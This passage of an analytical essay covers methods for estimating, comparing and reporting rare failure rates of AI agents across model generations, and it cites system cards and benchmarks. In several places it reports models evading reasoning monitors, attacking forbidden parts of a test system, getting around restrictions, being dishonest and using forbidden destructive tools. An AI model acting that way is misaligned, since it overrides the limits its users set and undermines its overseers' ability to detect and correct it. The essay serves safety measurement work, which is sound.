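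Cheaper testing has relaxed some of these limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they never proposed a fixed lowest failure rate that tests could establish, although others often cite one. They note that faster computers make very large simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging results then matter more. For an agent, a billion test runs with no recorded failures would prove little if the automatic grader couldn't recognise the failure in question.

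### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

Tests can provide information about failures that haven't happened yet if the team measures how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating how often each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour if it were asked repeatedly. A query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful one.

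One method extrapolates from how the chance of producing a behaviour grows among the riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 13.8 and 9.2, so the value falls by a third when queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the value for the riskiest one in 100,000 queries is 9.2 × (2/3)², or 4.1, which corresponds to a chance of about 1.7%. A deployment with 100,000 queries would probably contain about one query that risky.

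Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores after transforming each probability p to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives reason to expect a roughly straight line in many cases but not all.

The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest chance that any single query would succeed among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

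These results are encouraging, but estimates within a factor of ten may still be too imprecise for deciding whether an agent is safe enough. The tested deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but they note that real users may change how they use a model as they learn what it can do.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method did worse on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and for all eleven models the method's forecast of the highest chance was too low.

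Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. It can be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. For instance, if one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. No method of fitting the line can correct for this if the common prompts provide no information about the dangerous kind.

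Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training might lower a model's risk score without making it safer. Their method changes the model, so it can't correct a forecast for a model already in use.

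Either kind of forecast is harder for agents than for short answers. Estimating how often an agent would fail at a task may require repeating hours of work hundreds of times, and a grader has to recognise each failure straight away. The grader would give a good score to a code change with a flaw that nobody would notice for months.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling* to estimate how often rare failures occur. It samples answers from deliberately less safe versions of a model and weights each answer by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the altered version. If an altered version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This needs fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that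 deliberately causing severe failures can itself be dangerous.

Developers also need a sensible way to score such estimates. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only one in a million, but an infinite error on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores that stay finite when the estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

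## Comparing model generations and reporting the result

Two model generations can have different recorded failure rates for reasons unrelated to the models. In the running example, the reason is follow-up time. A team may also change what it counts as a failure, how it looks for failures, or which work it gives the agent. Each row below is a separate invented case in which one thing changed between generations.

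| What changed | True failure rate, old and new | Recorded rate, old and new | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up is shorter | 2.0% and 2.0% | 2.0% and 1.06% | False improvement |
| The team stops counting failures that users can fix in a minute, a quarter of the total | 2.0% and 2.0% | 2.0% and 1.5% | False improvement |
| A new monitor catches 80% of failures instead of 60% | 2.0% and 1.5% | 1.2% and 1.2% | Hidden improvement |
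| Half of the tasks are risky, up from a quarter | Lower for the new model on each kind of task | 2.0% and 2.4% | Improvement looks like a decline |
| Output doubles, so staff read 10% of the logs instead of 20% | 2.0% and 2.0% | 0.4% and 0.2% | False improvement |

### Making the comparison fair

The analyst counts failures within the same fixed window for both generations so that follow-up is equal. Over 30 days, each generation in the running example has 80 known failures in 10,000 outputs. The ratio of the two rates is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.36, so the new generation's failure rate could still be about a quarter lower or a third higher. A hazard ratio also uses the failures found between days 30 and 90, which narrows the interval to between 0.77 and 1.29. The team would need about 28,000 outputs from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall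 of a quarter in the 30-day rate. Even then, the comparison assumes that both generations' failures surface at the same pace.

If the definition of failure has changed, the team should apply a single definition to both generations. If the new definition is narrower, the team can reclassify the old failures in the log. If it is broader, someone has to recheck the old outputs that passed. Reviewers should not know which generation produced an output, because they may expect the newer model to do better.

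A team that has stored its old transcripts can run its new monitor on both generations. In the monitor example, the new monitor would catch failures in 1.6% of the old outputs and 1.2% of the new ones, correctly showing that the failure rate fell by a quarter. This works only if the stored transcripts include everything the monitor reads, such as the model's reasoning.

The same monitor can also be more sensitive to one model's failures than to another's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for misbehaviour at the higher severity levels. The flags were based on each model's written reasoning, where the card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases, it would have to catch only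 38% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. That would be a very large drop, and OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told it to. A smaller drop could still account for part of the difference.

Known incidents are useful for testing a new monitor. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI selected tasks with known misbehaviour, the result is weak evidence about unnoticed failures.

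When the mix of tasks changes, the analyst can compare failure rates within each kind of task and then weight both models' rates by the same mix. Statisticians call this *direct standardisation*. In the example with more risky tasks, the old model fails on 1% of routine tasks and 5% of risky ones, and the new model on 0.8% and 4%. With the old mix, the overall rates are 2.0% for the old model and 1.6% for the new one. With the new mix, they are 3.0% and 2.4%. The rates for the new mix are more useful if the company expects that mix to continue.

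Standardisation can only adjust for recorded differences. If both models are available at once, the team can avoid this problem by assigning each incoming task to one of them at random. The two groups then have similar tasks, users, follow-up and monitoring, apart from chance differences. However, the team must keep the old model running, and some users will get the worse model. If a customer's tasks depend on each other, it is better to randomly assign each customer, rather than each task, to a model.

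Growing volume can distort a comparison even when follow-up is equal. In the last row of the table, staff can read the same number of logs each month, and they find a failure only when they read its log. Dividing the failures found by the number of logs read, instead of by all outputs, gives 2% for both generations as long as staff choose the logs at random.

### When the next model arrives first

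The team should keep recording failures in a retired model's outputs, which stay in use, because it needs the delay curve to evaluate later models. The old model's failure rate can also inform an early estimate for the new one, within limits. Epidemiologists face a similar choice when estimating delays in a new outbreak. Charniga and colleagues think partly pooling data from different outbreaks is likely to be better than analysing the new one alone, but they advise checking whether the disease or its main routes of transmission have changed. When earlier knowledge influences the estimate, they recommend repeating the analysis with a much less informative prior.

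A simple version for agents gives the old generation's record a fraction of its full weight. Suppose the new model's true failure rate is 1%, half the old model's. Early on, the team knows of 5 failures in an effective sample of 500 outputs. Later, it knows of 53 in 5,300.

| Weight given to the old record | Old failures and outputs added | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 in 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
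| 3% | 6 in 300 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 20 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Full | 200 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% |

At full weight, the old model's record still dominates the later estimate, while at 3% it steadies the early estimate and then has little effect. The right weight depends on how much failure rates usually change between generations. Suppose that in about two thirds of past replacements the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate is then about 0.41. A count of k failures has a relative error of about 1/√k, which equals 0.41 when k is 6. The old rate therefore provides about as much evidence about the new model as six failures would, even though it was estimated from 200. Most developers have too few past models to estimate the usual change well, so the analyst should try several weights. When deciding whether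 the new model is better, the analyst should give the old record zero weight in the new model's estimate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another way to get an early estimate. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the old reply and has the new model write one. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and also tested the method retrospectively on other models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and some errors were much larger. For behaviours whose rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate substantially better than assuming the old model's rate would continue.

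Replaying stored requests works well for comparing models because both get the same tasks. For coding agents, OpenAI uses a language model to simulate the tools, so that the agent can't affect live systems. When this simulator had the project's files and a database of past tool responses, a program could distinguish simulated runs from real ones no better than chance. However, people may use a new model differently from the old one, and replaying requests can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also misses failures that would surface only later.

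### Testing several generations at once

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and grades the results immediately, so no model gets more follow-up than another. The team should run the old model again rather than reuse its published score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated testing because an agent's performance can degrade as the databases, tools and data formats around it change. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones because its policies, graders and datasets change.

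Scores on small benchmarks can vary a lot by chance. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gave six agents one scored attempt at each of 75 healthcare tasks and reports a clear and steady improvement across successive model generations. With 75 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. *HealthAgentBench* also discarded categories in which every agent passed every task, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on the original set.

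Choosing tasks that an old model failed distorts comparisons more seriously. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 2% of 10,000 tasks. If a team builds a benchmark from the old model's 200 failures and reuses its old results, the old model has a failure rate of 100%, while the new model fails on only about 4 of the 200 tasks. Rerunning the old model would correct this because its failures were random, but it would not help if the tasks targeted the old model's lasting weaknesses. OpenAI used attacks designed to defeat earlier models in one of its tests of Astra, and it notes in the card that those models' lower scores are therefore expected.

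Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, and also reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated faults in the tools. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

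Failure rates could still have fallen a lot, because the score measures something else. One of its components is consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Its score therefore drops from 1 to 0.36 when it improves from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, though the most common violations were still incorrect charges and refunds.

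Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers. When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, accuracy rose for all agents. Wrong reference answers can also make progress look smaller. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer, and the true failure rate halves from 10% to 5%. The measured rate then falls by only about a quarter, from 19% to 14.5%.

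More recently, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. Nearly all the models ran in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. The 53,100 runs took place between 7 and 20 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, compared with 61.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 61.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Overall, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion, and the rate ranged from 9.4% for Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

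For 90 of the tasks the grader was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested. People then checked a sample of its verdicts on individual criteria without seeing them, and agreed with 89.9% of 278. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. A rough correction is possible, because Koc and colleagues sampled passes and failures separately and the grader had failed 6% of all safety criteria:

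(6% × 10/17) + (94% × 3/84) = 3.5% + 3.4% = 6.9%

The corrected rate is close to the grader's 6% because the grader's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. But on these figures the grader caught only about half of the real failures, and the standard error of the corrected rate is about 2 percentage points. In a separate check, the grader judged 40 submissions more than once and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. With errors of this size, the gap in safety failures between Astra (9.4%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (9.7%) is little evidence that Astra fails less often.

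The ranking also depended on the definition of success. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed because the agent didn't name all the files it had relied on. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose to 74.7%, and Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses. Safety rates also depended on whether the analysis included runs that left no files and so failed every criterion. The harnesses' average safety failure rates ranged from 14.5% to 17.5% for all runs, but from 14.3% to 14.7% without those runs.

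A benchmark can support a claim that one model is better at certain tasks under certain conditions, but estimating the failure rate in use requires outputs from actual use. The 62.5% pass rate and 9.4% safety failure rate don't estimate how often Astra fails in use, because real users have other tasks and may notice and correct mistakes. The measured improvement between models also depends on the setup. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult office tasks, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as data leaks in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%, which makes Astra's rate 82% lower. With the default instructions about asking for confirmation, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, which makes Astra's rate 62% lower.

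### What a published rate should state

Readers can't judge a failure rate without knowing how it was calculated. The table lists what to publish with the rate and what can go wrong otherwise.

| Item | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Numerator, with the definition and unit of failure | Readers confuse affected runs with incidents, or minor failures with severe ones |
| Denominator | It may include outputs that could not have failed in this way |
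| Model versions | An unannounced update disappears into an average |
| Data cut and range of follow-up times | A young generation looks safer than an old one |
| Share of outputs checked, and how staff chose them | Readers take unchecked outputs for successes |
| Detector sensitivity and false-alarm rate | A weak monitor looks like a safe agent |
| Bounds or interval | A difference due to chance looks real |
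| Assumptions, especially about delays | Readers take an estimate for a count |
| Date of the next revision | A provisional figure becomes permanent |

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) is a good example of how to choose the denominator. It reports that agents used a forbidden destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs in which one was available, or 0.9%. Dividing by all 54,000 runs would have given 0.14%.

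Charniga and colleagues advise publishing estimates of epidemic delays both with and without the correction for right truncation. They also recommend reporting the sample size and the stage of the epidemic, and sharing anonymised data on individual cases so others can repeat the analysis. An agent's developer can similarly publish the uncorrected failure rate next to the corrected one.

A poor report of the running example might be:

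> Version 2.0 fails on only 1.06% of tasks, down from 2% for version 1.0. This is an improvement of 47%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the improvement comes entirely from shorter follow-up. A good report needs more space:

> By 31 October 2026, after 30 to 90 days of follow-up, users and engineers had found 106 failures (results that someone had to correct) in the 10,000 tasks that version 2.0 completed on 2 August, 1 September and 1 October, a rate of 1.06%. Within 30 days, 0.8% of tasks had a known failure, the same as for version 1.0. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.73 to 1.36, so version 2.0 could be better or worse. If failures surface at the same pace as they did for version 1.0, about 2.0% of tasks will have a known failure within 180 days (95% interval 1.5% to 2.5%). That estimate could fall to 1.5% if failures surface faster, or rise to 2.8% if they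 surface more slowly. The known failures came from complaints and crash logs, which cover all tasks. Nobody has read a random sample of the remaining outputs or measured what share of real failures users report, so the true rate may be higher. No known failure damaged an outside system. The 95% upper limit for such failures is 0.057%, if they are independent, surface as quickly as other failures and are always recognised. The next revisions are due on 30 December 2026 and 30 March 2027.

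A headline could reduce this to two findings, that the versions show no difference after 30 days and that about 2% of tasks will probably fail within 180 days. The details need to be available to anyone who wants to check them.

### How AI companies report rare failures

Anthropic's account of its July 2026 review gave a numerator, a denominator and the dates of discovery. It left out two narrower denominators: the number of runs for each model and the number of runs with a working internet connection.

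The overview of the GPT-6 Astra card names both models, describes the tasks and gives the number of tasks, but reports the result only as roughly half as many flags for Astra as for Sol. The precision of that ratio depends on the number of flags. If Sol had 15 flags and Astra 7, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.2 to 1.1, and Astra might be no better. With 1,000 and 470 flags, it would run from 0.42 to 0.52. The card does advise readers to treat the simulation as a signal about risk inside OpenAI rather than a direct measure of safety outside it.

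In a test with extremely hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked forbidden parts of the test system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also warns in the card that this doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. By the rule of three, the upper limit on Astra's rate of such attacks would be about 1% after 300 runs without one and 0.1% after 3,000, but only for tasks like those in the test.

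Some published rates are only upper limits. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%. A reader needs the number of completions to know whether such a figure is a rounded rate or a statistical upper limit. If 0.0002% were a 95% upper limit after finding no cases, it would require 1.5 million completions. These rates are per completion, which is one response from the model, and an agent may need many completions for a single task. If a task takes 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 1% of tasks are affected.

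### Charts and revisions

A chart of failure rates by production month can mislead even when every point is correct. At the data cut in the running example, the known failure rates are 1.5% for August, 1.2% for September and 0.8% for October. A line through these points shows the rate nearly halving in two months. The analyst should instead plot the 30-day rate, which is 0.8% in all three months, and end the line at the last month with complete follow-up.

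If readers also want to see the eventual rate, the chart can show a corrected estimate with its interval for each month. Recent months need a different style, such as hollow points on a shaded background, and a label like "incomplete, will rise", because a paler colour alone is easy to overlook. The number of outputs and their age at the data cut should appear under each month.

Failure counts will rise after publication, and readers may conclude that the model is getting worse. The team can prevent this by publishing the expected rise in advance. In the running example, the September and October outputs should produce about 29 more known failures by 30 November. The revision should separate the reasons for the change, as in this invented case.

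| September and October outputs | Known failures |
|---|---|
| As published for 31 October | 76 |
| Surfaced in November | +31 |
| Found by a new review of old logs | +10 |
| Reclassified as not a failure | −3 |
| As published for 30 November | 114 |

The simple rate for these 8,000 outputs rises from 0.95% to 1.43%, but the 31 failures that surfaced in November are close to the forecast. If 60 had surfaced, the team would have reason to suspect a higher failure rate or faster detection. The team found ten failures by looking harder, so it should run the same review on the old generation before comparing the two generations again.

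Earlier versions of the figures should stay available, each with its data cut. The Astra card includes a dated change log with reasons for its revisions. According to an entry for 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Readers can then tell that the scores changed because of the test, not the model.

### A quick figure or a complete one

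If the agent stays in use while the organisation waits for complete data, more tasks will fail. At 5,000 tasks a month and a 2% failure rate, it would complete 25,000 more tasks between 31 October and 30 March, and about 500 of them would eventually fail. If the organisation tolerates a failure rate of at most 1.5%, the provisional estimate of 2.0% is already a good reason to restrict the agent or check its work more closely. More follow-up is useful to the organisation only if it could change that decision.

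Publishing early also has risks. People may keep quoting the first figure long after a revision, and a developer that can choose its date has an incentive to publish soon after release, when the simple rate is lowest. Repeated comparisons also make false findings more likely. A team that tests for a difference between two equally good models at five evenly spaced data cuts, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one at least once.

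Fixed publication dates and a stricter threshold for early comparisons reduce these risks. A provisional report can safely include the same-age comparison and a range for the eventual rate, but a claim that the eventual rate has improved should wait until enough outputs are mature. Severe incidents should be reported before the count is complete because other people may need to protect themselves. Anthropic reported its first three break-ins six days after finding them and disclosed a fourth about six weeks later. Waiting for a complete count would have left outsiders uninformed for those six weeks.

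If the team has backtested its method on earlier models, publishing those results next to a provisional figure gives readers some basis for trusting the figure.
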